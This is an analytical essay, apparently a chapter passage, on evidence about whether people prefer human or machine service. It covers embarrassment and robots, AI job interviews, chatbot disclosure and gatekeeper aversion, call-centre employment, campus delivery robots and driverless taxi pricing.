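Holthöwer and van Doorn looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by showing ads to 11,815 Facebook users in Britain. An ad about preventing obesity got clicks 1.26% of the time when it featured a robot adviser and 0.74% when it featured a human. For a less embarrassing ad about fitness and diet, the rates were 0.93% and 0.73%, a difference small enough to be chance. The robot's advantage was 0.32 percentage points larger for the embarrassing ad, which is the comparison that matters. With roughly 3,000 users per ad,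 that could easily be chance too, so the results fit the theory but don't add much support for it.

An online experiment with 407 participants gives better evidence about the reason. Participants imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy staffed by a robot or a human. Those who imagined having a sexually transmitted disease expected to feel less judged by the robot (2.77 on a seven-point scale, against 4.10 for the human) and were slightly more willing to use its pharmacy (5.48 against 5.15). Those who imagined having an ear infection expected to feel equally unjudged by both and were more willing to use the human's pharmacy (5.94 against 5.24). In these imagined situations, the robot had an advantage only when people had a condition they might be judged for.

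The advantage also depended on the robot looking like a machine. In another experiment by Holthöwer and van Doorn, participants felt more judged by a highly human-like robot than by a plainer one and were less willing to get an embarrassing product from it.

### A job interview with an AI

The purpose of a job interview is to judge the applicant, so Jabarian and Henkel's experiment is a useful test of how much people want to avoid a human judge. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let applicants choose in the other 13,396 cases. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The AI and the recruiters used the same interview guide. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores before deciding whether to make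 an offer.

The figures below come from Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version and cover the applicants without a choice.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people in work after a month. The extra offers do not seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Among those who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed a month later. Jabarian and Henkel add in the July 2026 version of their paper that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring research, gives the retention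 gain in the 2026 version as 18%.

The AI's interviews were more thorough and more consistent, which probably helps explain the results. The median AI interview covered nine of the 14 possible topics, compared with five for human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel argue that recruiters vary in how they run interviews, which adds noise to what the firm learns about applicants. They argue that the AI reduces this noise while still responding to each person.

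Most of the firm's own recruiters failed to predict these results. In a survey of 173 of them after the experiment, only 15% expected the AI to produce a higher offer rate and only 13% expected better retention, while 61% thought its interviews would be of lower quality. They had reason to hope that the AI would do badly, but their mistake suggests caution in relying on professionals' forecasts of whether machines can do their jobs.

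### Why the applicants chose the AI

In Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, Jabarian said that the choice was "not just a convenience issue". Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists two other possible reasons: a sense that the AI is fair or objective, and a more standardised interview.

Convenience clearly made applicants more likely to choose the AI. It offered an earlier interview, and the firm also presented the choice in a way that favoured it. If applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already on the phone with the AI might well decide to get the interview over with. But at the recruitment sites, human recruiters asked the question and 69% of applicants still chose the AI, a share that scheduling alone can't easily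 explain.

The AI process was also not as fast as it seemed. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human. Few applicants could have known this, but those who wanted to start work quickly might have picked the human if they had.

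Applicants may also have chosen the AI to improve their chances of getting the job. Those who chose it did worse on the language test and slightly worse on the analytical test (47.5 out of 100, against 49.8), and weaker applicants might expect a recruiter to notice their faults more readily. But fear of embarrassment could also explain these scores, since people with shaky English have more reason to dread speaking it to a recruiter. The test scores therefore can't separate a wish for the job (outcome value) from a wish to avoid a person (negative process value).

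The evidence on bias is suggestive but thin. In a survey after the interviews, 3.3% of applicants assigned to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those assigned to a human. Only 14% of the applicants the firm contacted completed the survey, and the human group's figure is based on about 20 people. More importantly, applicants chose their interviewer before the interview. They also knew that a human would review it, so the AI could spare them a recruiter's rude remark but not a prejudiced decision.

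The same survey is evidence against fear of judgement as the main explanation. If applicants found human recruiters intimidating, those assigned to the AI should have reported less stress, but the two groups rated their stress and comfort almost the same. They were also about equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend, though the AI group found the conversation less natural. A minority may still have felt much more relaxed with the AI, and people who disliked the experience may not have replied.

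General attitudes toward AI explain only a little of this preference. Of the surveyed applicants who expected AI to be good for them at work, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them. Convenience was probably a major reason, and some applicants probably also hoped for better odds or an easier conversation, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much each reason contributed.

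The 78% also might not last if employers began to draw conclusions from which interviewer an applicant chose. In the follow-up analysis, which Chicago Booth summarises, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi model three situations. If firms ignore the choice, workers gain and firms lose, because applicants choose whichever method makes them look better. If firms use the choice as information and applicants don't realise it, firms and high-ability applicants gain at the expense of weaker ones. If everyone knows that the choice reveals something about the applicant, firms and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

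In that last situation, an applicant who still prefers to talk to the AI might ask for a human to avoid looking weak. These results come from a model built on the experiment's data, and no one has yet observed a firm go through all three cases.

In another field experiment, jobseekers avoided AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* studied 4,562 jobseekers and found that participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI, rather than humans, would match them with employers. That AI influenced who got matched, while the one in the Philippines only asked questions. Jobseekers may also have expected AI matching to bring more competition, in which case they were reluctant because they thought their chances were worse, not because they disliked machines.

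The experiment offers limited evidence about demand for human service because job applicants differ from paying customers. An applicant pays nothing for the interview and does it only to get the job, whereas a therapy client pays for the conversation itself. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in a low-wage country costs the firm about $2.48 with a human and between $1.30 and $3.03 with an AI, but any saving goes to the firm, not the applicant.

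### Shame in caring work

Patients often have to tell a doctor, nurse or therapist things they would rather hide, so fear of judgement should matter in caring roles as well. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research in which embarrassment led patients to delay seeking help for chest pain and for urological and breast cancers. If a machine gets embarrassed patients to ask for help sooner, it could be worth using even when a human would provide better care.

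The best evidence they cite on disclosure is a randomised trial by Ahmad and colleagues on screening for partner violence, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2009. Patients at doctors' offices were significantly more willing to report domestic abuse on an electronic questionnaire than in an interview with a person. This is stronger evidence than imagined trips to a pharmacy because the patients were real and the subject was serious. The trial suggests that some people find it easier to disclose abuse when nobody is listening, and a paper form might have had a similar effect. Because the questionnaire did not respond to patients' disclosures, the trial does not show whether they would want a machine to comfort or advise them afterwards.

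An AI that does respond may lose some of this advantage. Holthöwer and van Doorn describe an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which people having a medical examination were less embarrassed when a plain technical box gave the instructions than when a lifelike robot did. They also cite Schuetzler and colleagues, who found that people answered sensitive questions less honestly when a conversational agent was more human-like. Developers who make a care robot or a therapy chatbot seem warm and attentive may therefore make it harder to confide in.

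Embarrassment doesn't always make people prefer machines, even for intimate tasks. Holthöwer and van Doorn report that many of the older adults Smarr and colleagues interviewed preferred a robot's help with housekeeping and medication reminders but a human's help with shaving and getting dressed. If fear of judgement were the only influence, we would expect the reverse. The interviewees may not have trusted a robot with a razor, or may have found being handled by a machine more degrading than being seen by a person.

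Someone might also have reason to want a human to hear a shameful secret. A client who believes that a machine cannot judge her may get little from its acceptance, whereas a therapist who could have thought less of her and evidently doesn't may relieve the shame itself. How much people value a person's acceptance is a separate question from how readily they disclose. A clinic could let patients first report abuse or addiction on a screen and then have a nurse talk to them about it, which would leave most of the caring to a person.

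## Chatbots in customer service

A customer asking about a missing parcel has little to be embarrassed about, so a chatbot lacks the advantage that embarrassment gave the pharmacy robot. Many customers dislike chatbots, for at least three possible reasons. Some may react to the label "chatbot" alone. Others may expect the bot to waste their time by failing and then passing them to a human. The bot may also give bad answers. Better technology should reduce failures and bad answers but might not change how people react to the label, so it matters how much of the dislike each reason explains.

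### Being told that the caller is a bot

The best-known estimate of the label effect in sales comes from *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019). In this field experiment, more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a loan-renewal sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the calls were highly structured.

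The bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not identify itself. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a bot reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing the bot therefore reduced purchases partly because customers mistakenly believed it was worse, and not only because they disliked machines. Purchases fell less when the bot identified itself later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

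The 80% is an estimate for unsolicited sales calls with 2019 technology, and it would be a mistake to apply it to customer service in general. These customers had not asked for a call, and they could hang up on a machine without offending anyone. Someone whose bank card has stopped working needs an answer and will probably put up with more from a machine.

A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose voice chatbot phones drivers to offer them loads. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot.

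The truck drivers stood to earn money from the call, which may explain the difference between the two studies better than people getting used to bots or the bots improving. The outcomes also differ, since responding to a call commits a driver to less than renewing a loan commits a borrower. The experiment with the drivers predates today's voice agents, as a working paper on it, *Chatbots in Logistics*, came out in December 2022.

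There is still little field evidence on modern language models. The most relevant trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), covered 20 websites selling furniture, beauty products, hotel stays and holiday rentals. Between May and September 2026, the sites randomly offered visitors a chat with either their usual staff or an AI sales agent that introduced itself as an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with the AI and 11.20% of those with staff went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead. Customer satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for the AI and 4.43 for the staff.

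The trial had no undisclosed AI for comparison, so it does not directly measure the effect of disclosure. But if disclosure still removed 80% of sales, the same AI would have converted about 55% of its chats without the disclosure, five times the rate of the sites' own staff. That is hard to believe, so the effect on these visitors was probably far below 80%.

However, these figures may omit people who dislike bots so strongly that they never started a chat with one. Tannenbaum also runs the company that sells the agent, found many of the trial's websites through business contacts, and reports no outside registration or statistical review.

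Some evidence also suggests that the label still matters for language models. Holtz discusses a long-running trial by Choi and colleagues in which an Asian car-sales platform showed shoppers summaries written by a language model. Labelling the summaries as AI-written increased engagement early in the decision but reduced purchases later, compared with identical unlabelled summaries.

In the laboratory, labelling a service "chatbot" or "live agent" has had little effect by itself on which one people choose. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025), 113 people tried a 20-second interaction with each, then chose one for a longer interaction. Fifty-six chose the live agent. A sample of that size can't rule out a split of about 60 to 40 in either direction, and the live agent was only a set of screens. When Kagan and colleagues later used research assistants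 as the agents, they found a small but statistically significant reluctance to use the bot.

The label effect therefore looks modest when customers start the conversation themselves. No published trial seems to have repeated the 2019 comparison with a modern voice agent, so it is unknown whether the effect has shrunk for unsolicited sales calls. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which a language model phones a planned 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. It tests whether customers cooperate more if the AI explains why it is calling, but its registry entry has no results yet.

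### Expecting to be passed on to a human

Many companies use a chatbot as a gatekeeper that handles the requests it can and passes the rest to a human agent. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent customer service episode. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users reached the chatbot in under a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of people who contacted a live agent. But the chatbots solved 34% to 42% of requests, while the agents solved 79% to 87%.

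With success rates like these, avoiding the bot can be rational even for someone who doesn't care whether she talks to a person. Suppose the queue for an agent lasts 10 minutes and the agent then takes 5 minutes to solve the problem. The bot answers at once and takes 6 minutes, after which it has either solved the problem or sent the customer to the back of the same queue. If p is the bot's chance of success, then

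expected minutes with the bot first = 6 + (1 − p) × 15

| Bot's chance of success | Expected minutes, bot first | Minutes, straight to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 15 |
| 40% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | 15 |
| 80% | 9 | 15 |

At the success rates in the survey, the two options take about equally long. But a customer usually knows something about her problem. If she wants to dispute an unusual charge, she might estimate the bot's chance of success at 20%, in which case queuing for an agent would save her three minutes on average.

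Even if the bot has a 40% chance of resolving her problem, she has reasons to avoid it. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) points out that a transfer from a chatbot often restarts the process. If explaining the problem again takes 3 minutes, the expected time with the bot rises to 16.8 minutes. Without that delay, the bot still averages 15 minutes, but each call takes either 6 minutes or 21, so the agent is the better choice for someone with a meeting in 20 minutes.

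A researcher could easily mistake this behaviour for a preference for human contact. Suppose the two options are equally good when the bot's chance is 40%, so half of customers choose the agent. A researcher who counted only the time until someone answers would record a wait 10 minutes shorter for the bot. With g at 0.05 per minute, the logit model would then give d = 0.5 and a human premium of 10 minutes, although the true premium is zero.

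In the first of Kagan and colleagues' main experiments, 597 participants each made 33 choices between an agent who always solved the problem after a wait and a bot that might fail. They knew the bot's chance of success, which ranged from 25% to 75%, and how long each stage would take. Before being paid, they had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so a bad choice could mean a longer wait.

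Participants used the bot more when it was faster or more reliable. But when it was quicker on average, the share choosing it was still 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if participants had only wanted to save time. Most of this gap remained when the experimenters offered two unnamed processes, with no mention of bots or agents.

To find out why, Kagan and colleagues also ran a version in which the unnamed two-stage process always went through both stages, with the same expected total time as before. People who only wanted to save time would have chosen it in 5.5 of every 11 decisions. Participants chose it in about 4.5, so they apparently disliked being passed on even when they knew it would happen. They chose the two-stage process even less often when its length was uncertain. Kagan and colleagues call the combined dislike of being passed on and of uncertain length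 *gatekeeper aversion*.

Naming the options "chatbot" and "live agent" lowered the bot's share by at most about another 10 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant only when the waits were longer. The waits were still only a minute or two and nobody had a real problem to solve, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to a call about a cancelled flight. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports that people used the bot less when the difference between human and machine was more realistic. Even so, most of the reluctance came from how the service was organised.

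Companies could reduce people's reluctance to use a chatbot without making the bot more capable. Displaying the average total time for each option raised the share of people who chose the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer. Kagan and colleagues also estimate that a company could cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% if customers the bot had failed to help waited 10% less for an agent than those who went straight to one.

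### Bad answers and small talk

The survey's success rates suggest poor performance is a large part of the problem. Respondents rated their satisfaction with chatbots at 2.2 out of 5 and with live agents at 3.1. Those figures rely on respondents' memories, and some of the chats probably involved older bots that could only follow a script.

Tannenbaum's trial compared two AI agents that had the same label but performed differently. Visitors to 100 websites saw one or the other, with the same chat window, greeting and disclosure. One agent ran on a model that Tannenbaum's company had trained on sales conversations, and the other on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2. About 8.1% of visitors started a chat in both groups, but those who talked to the specialised agent were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a lead. The specialised agent asked what customers needed before recommending anything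 in 82% of chats, compared with 61% for the other. The label can't explain the difference in results, but the evidence again comes from the seller of the better-performing agent.

For some customers, the realistic alternative to a bot is no help at all. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform. Tannenbaum reports that in one of them, a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, without increasing returns or lowering ratings. Some shoppers were evidently willing to use it, but nobody knows how many would have preferred a person.

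A friendlier chatbot can make customers less satisfied, though it might help if they miss human warmth. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, each with about 390 to 400 participants, who read exchanges between a customer and an AI representative. In the first, satisfaction averaged 4.91 when the AI made small talk and 5.79 when it kept to business. In the second, participants found the small talk unexpected and awkward, which explained much of the fall in satisfaction.

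In another of the experiments, participants earned points that they believed were worth money and could give some to the AI's future development. They gave 5.40 out of 10 points to the chatty AI and 6.03 to the other. Satisfaction also depended on the topic of the small talk. The score was 4.92 when the topic related to the purchase, such as coffee preferences in a coffee machine shop, and 3.69 when it was unrelated, such as the flu season.

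The experiments did not include a human representative who made the same remarks. Dharmaputri and colleagues cite earlier research in which small talk between people improved service, but a customer in a hurry may not want it from a person either. The participants also only imagined being customers, and a lonely customer might enjoy the chat.

Other research on humanlike bots gives mixed advice. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) found that humanlike bots lowered satisfaction among angry customers because they raised expectations they then failed to meet. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, recommends emojis, humour and personalisation to offset the harm from disclosing that the agent is a bot. In the truck-driver experiment, interjections and filler words made drivers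 more likely to respond and partly offset the effect of disclosure. They may have worked better than conversation because they take almost no time and don't imply that the bot will help.

### What the surveys left out

These findings are consistent with surveys such as Gartner's and Metrigy's, in which 80% to 90% of people want a human. Human agents solve about twice as many problems as bots, so people who say they prefer a human may just be correctly predicting who will fix their problem. Verint's survey results also support this explanation.

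Some survey sponsors also have a stake in the result. AnswerConnect, for example, sells human call answering, so it benefits when a large share of respondents say they prefer a human. The answers may still be true, but the sponsor chooses which question to ask and which result to put in the headline.

It would be more informative to ask customers whether they would wait 10 minutes for a person if a bot had a 90% chance of solving the problem immediately. Varying the wait and the bot's chance of success across respondents would give an estimate of how many minutes customers would wait to get a person instead of a bot. When a survey asks only whether people prefer humans, each respondent has to assume these numbers based on her last bad experience.

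### Why companies choose bots

A company can save money by replacing its agents with a bot, even if its customers don't prefer the bot. Tannenbaum puts the cost of a chat at $3.40 with a human and $0.06 with the AI. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a cost of $2 to $10 for a call with a person and pennies for one with an AI.

Suppose each sale earns a company $50 before the cost of the chat, and 11.2% of chats with a human lead to a sale. The average chat then earns $5.60, or $2.20 after paying the human. A bot would be less profitable than the human if it lost more than about 60% of those sales. If sales fell by 80%, as in the 2019 experiment, the company would do better to keep its staff. If they fell by 11%, the company would lose about 62 cents in sales per chat but save $3.34 by using the bot.

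Customers' wishes have even less influence after the sale. A customer might be willing to pay $5 to talk to a person, more than the extra cost of providing one, but most companies don't charge for support and so can't collect that money. They lose only if she takes her business elsewhere, which is difficult in the middle of a two-year phone contract. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which customers disliked service bots because they thought the company was using bots to save money at customers' expense. A discount might settle that complaint, since it is about who gets the savings.

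Klarna, a Swedish company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, is the best-known case of a company changing course. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) describes how the company introduced AI in customer service and laid off hundreds of workers, then found that it needed human experts for complicated cases. This is mainly evidence that the AI could not handle those cases, although commentators often treat it as a victory for human contact.

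Klarna is still introducing AI services. In November 2026 it gave a small group of early users an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). The assistant works through WhatsApp and iMessage, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). The company seems to be moving towards AI for routine requests and people for difficult ones. Under the gatekeeper arithmetic, this would also be the best choice for a customer who could tell which kind of request she had.

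The LessWrong post mentions a few other prominent companies that let call-centre workers go and soon rehired them. It attributes the slow pace of automation mainly to technology that isn't ready, but also claims that consumers strongly prefer people. Readers can't tell from a rehiring which explanation applies unless the company also publishes how often the bot failed and how many customers asked for a person before trying it.

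The Chinese retailer Alibaba went in the other direction. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI handled eligible chats under workers' supervision, and the workers handled the rest themselves. Alibaba began extending the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left little time to study how customers had reacted. Eligibility depended on the chat and not on a customer's request, so use of the system is a measure of adoption rather than of customers' preferences.

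### Call-centre jobs

Employment figures reflect all these influences. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, but has since stalled or fallen while other office work has grown.

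The timing suggests that AI is partly responsible, and employers' plans suggest that cutting costs is a motive. The call-centre operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said that AI agents could make customer support 25% to 50% cheaper. These savings do not depend on callers preferring a machine.

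The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and that the industry is still growing. That figure includes IT and other office services as well as call centres. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI may be making it easier to trade labour across countries by reducing language barriers. If so, a company that uses AI could hire more people abroad while employing fewer at home.

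A fall of 5.3% is small given that an AI chat can cost about 2% as much as a human one. If bots could do the whole job and customers didn't mind, companies would presumably have cut far more. The figure doesn't show why they haven't. Bots may still fail too often, managers may fear losing customers, or replacing a large call centre may take years.

### Rules about bots and human agents

Most new rules on AI in customer service require companies to disclose the bot, not to provide a person. *AI Disclosure in Customer Service* (Gomez, 2026), a guide from a company that sells AI support software, covers disclosure rules in the EU, California, Utah and Maine. It also cites a survey by the communications company Twilio in which 76% of consumers wanted an AI to identify itself at the start, but only 32% of businesses made this a priority. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to tell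 people when they are dealing with an AI, so a European company repeating the 2019 experiment could probably no longer include an undisclosed bot.

A right to reach a human exists in some narrower settings. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers ask for a person if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. This right applies before the contract is signed and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026. Even with such a right, a company with few agents and a long queue could push most customers towards the bot.

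## Habit and repeated use

Some customers who try a chatbot only because the queue for an agent is long will choose it next time even when there is no queue. If this is common, surveys of people who haven't used a chatbot yet will overstate how long their reluctance lasts.

Repeated use doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose two people always choose a delivery robot over a human courier. One liked the robot from the start, while the other tried it by chance and got used to it. Their records look the same, but if both had started with a courier, only the first would have switched to the robot.

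The logit model can include habit with one more term:

D = d − b × (price gap) − g × (wait gap) + h × (last choice)

The variable "last choice" is 1 if the person used the human last time, −1 if she used the machine, and 0 if she is new to the service. The strength of the habit effect is h, which covers more than habit in the everyday sense. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) also lists learning and switching costs as reasons one purchase can affect the next.

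In the invented group with d = 0.405 and b = 0.1, the typical member would pay about $4 extra for a human. With h at 0.75, she would now pay about $12 extra for the human if she used the human last time, or about $3 extra for the machine if she used the machine. A researcher who ignored habit might think these two choices came from people with opposite tastes. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) describes a related error, in which researchers leave past choices out of a model and mistake habit for indifference to price.

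A stable preference can also look like habit. Suppose half of a group choose the robot 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and past choices have no effect on anyone. Among people who chose the robot last time, 68% will choose it again, compared with 32% of those who chose the human last time. This 36-percentage-point gap arises only because a person's last choice helps predict which half they belong to.

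### Parcels on Chinese campuses

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied real choices between robots and couriers at 32 university parcel stations run by Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao. Recipients can collect a parcel themselves or use an app to pay for delivery by a robot vehicle or a human courier. The data cover 241,517 deliveries to 61,630 users between January and November 2024. Robots made 57% of the deliveries, and couriers made the rest.

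The table shows, in percentage points, how several factors changed the chance that a user chose the robot. The second column compares parcels ordered by different users, and the third compares parcels ordered by the same user.

| Factor | Between users | Same user |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-sensitive product | +11.49 | +2.3 |
| Bad weather | −1.63 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Parcel worth 1% more | +0.01 | +0.003 |
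| Last delivery was by robot | +24.6 | Not estimated |
| Last delivery was by courier | −49.7 | Not estimated |

In Li and colleagues' regression, a 1% increase in a parcel's value makes robot delivery about 0.01 percentage points more likely, not 0.97% more likely as they report. The regression uses the logarithm of the value, so the coefficient of 0.0097 must be divided by 100 to give the effect of a 1% increase. Even doubling the value would add less than one percentage point.

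The privacy effect fits the earlier evidence on embarrassment, since the sensitive products were items such as condoms, sex toys and lingerie. It falls from 11.49 points to 2.3 when the comparison is between parcels ordered by the same user, so most of it seems to come from differences between people who order these products and people who don't. Li and colleagues also write that bad weather weakens the privacy effect, but their own estimate has the opposite sign.

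Past choices predict current ones far better than anything else in the table. Both figures use people with no earlier delivery as the baseline, which could easily explain why the courier figure is twice the robot figure even if couriers don't create a stronger habit. Suppose 70% of newcomers choose the robot, which leaves little room for an increase. The share choosing it would be about 95% after a robot delivery and about 20% after a courier delivery. In that case, about 95% of robot users and 80% of courier users would repeat their choice.

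So people who turned down the robot once tended to turn it down again, but habit may not be the reason. The estimates for past choices don't adjust for each user's lasting preferences, so they have the same problem as the example with two halves. They also don't fully adjust for differences between stations. If the robot serves one campus particularly well, people there will keep choosing it even if they have no habit.

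The study's price data are better evidence of how firm these preferences are. Four stations changed a delivery fee during the year, and Li and colleagues compared the same users' choices before and after the change, using other stations as a control. A yuan is worth about 14 US cents.

| Change in fee | Change in robot's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Courier, from 2 yuan to 1 | −27.2 |
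| Courier, from 1 yuan to free | −19.7 |
| Robot, from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 | −14.7 |
| Robot, from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 | −1.3 |

A difference of 14 cents was enough to make many people switch away from the robot, whether they had been using it out of habit, taste or both. But each estimate comes from a single station, so another local change at the same time could have distorted it.

The study is weak evidence about the general public. People collected about 97% of the 7.45 million parcels themselves, and nobody knows which service they would have picked if they had wanted delivery. Students are probably more comfortable with robots than most people, and a campus is easier for a robot to navigate than a city. The two services could also differ in fee and speed, and the regressions adjust for this imperfectly. One of the five authors works for Alibaba. A courier handing over a parcel provides very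 little human contact, so people who chose a robot gave up little of it.

### Driverless taxis

People usually spend longer with a taxi driver than with a courier, and in San Francisco they can choose a driverless Waymo taxi instead. The ride-comparison app Obi collected nearly 90,000 fare offers there from Uber, Lyft and Waymo in spring 2025, and EVMagz gives the average fares. Obi (2026) repeated the comparison between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, and published median fares.

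| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 (average) | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 |
| Turn of 2026 (median) | $17.25 | $14.94 | $12.99 |

In the first study, Waymo was 31% more expensive than Uber and 41% more expensive than Lyft. Obi puts the later gap at 12% to 27%, although its published medians give gaps of 15% and 33%. It attributes the narrower gap partly to lower Waymo fares and partly to higher Uber and Lyft fares. Waymo also had the longest waits in 2025, particularly in the afternoon and evening, according to heise's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition*.

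Anyone who pays more and waits longer to avoid a driver has a negative human premium. But Obi recorded the fares offered, not the rides people took, so its data don't show how common such riders are. A company with few cars can fill them with the keenest customers. In the hypothetical group where 60% prefer the human at equal prices, 29% would still choose the machine if it cost $5 more.

Some riders may be switching from human drivers to Waymo. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the market could also explain this.

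Riders may also pay extra for reasons other than the absence of a driver. Waymo advertises comfort and safety. A passenger who wants a nicer car, or who thinks the software drives more carefully, cares about the result of the service and might be just as happy with a careful human driver in the same car.

The quoted fares leave out tips, which narrow the price gap because Waymo has no driver to tip. At the 2026 medians, a Waymo ride costs $2.31 more than an untipped Uber ride, but a 20% tip brings the Uber total to about $17.93, which is more than the Waymo fare.

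Novelty probably matters too. Obi's Ashwini Anburajan said that riders were willing to pay more partly because they were excited about the technology and partly because they had a real preference for sometimes riding without a driver. The excitement should fade with use, though the preference might last. To measure that preference separately, a company would have to offer the same car at the same fare with and without a person in it. Tesla's robotaxis still carried a human safety driver in January 2026, but comparing them with Waymo can't isolate the preference because Tesla's median fare was only $7.39 and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports longer waits.

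Obi also surveyed more than 500 riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Of those who had used Waymo, 70% preferred it to Uber or Lyft. The share could be lower if everyone tried Waymo, because people who like the idea of a driverless car are more likely to try one.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 riders prefer driverless cars, 700 prefer drivers, and a ride never changes anyone's mind. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second try Waymo, 180 of its users will prefer driverless cars and 70 will prefer drivers. A survey of those users would find that 72% prefer driverless cars, although only 30% of all riders do. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) surveyed 336 robotaxi users in the Chinese city of Wuhan, so their sample also leaves out people who never tried the service.

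People's comfort with driverless cars seems to have grown quickly. In Obi's second survey, 63% said they were comfortable with them, up from 35% in spring 2025. But the first survey covered riders in three cities and the second covered consumers in every state with a driverless service, so some of the increase may come from asking different people.

Loyalty to Waymo can also have financial causes. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a plan with priority matching and 10% credits. These give a subscriber a reason to take her next ride with Waymo even if she has no feelings about drivers.

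First robotaxi rides can be just as accidental. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said they had tried the service out of curiosity, on a friend's suggestion or because of discount coupons. One said that a trip costing about 30 yuan by taxi cost seven or eight by robotaxi. Coupon users are less likely to have started out as enthusiasts, so it would be useful to know how many kept riding once they had to pay full price.

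### Telling habit from taste

Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, point out that lasting tastes and past choices both make people choose the same thing again. To separate the two causes, researchers need to observe the same people several times and use the order of their choices.

Some people who choose four times start with the human, end with the robot, and choose each once in between. Their order is either human, human, robot, robot or human, robot, human, robot. If past choices have no effect, the two orders are equally likely for any given person, because both contain two of each choice. Habit makes the first order more common, because it has one switch instead of three.

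The table applies this to two invented groups of 10,000 people. In the taste group, half choose the robot 80% of the time and half choose it 20% of the time. In the habit group, everyone has the same neutral taste but repeats their last choice 68% of the time. The repeat rate is 68% in both groups, so two choices per person are not enough to tell the groups apart.

| Order of choices | Taste group | Habit group |
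|---|---|---|
| Human, human, robot, robot | 256 | 740 |
| Human, robot, human, robot | 256 | 164 |

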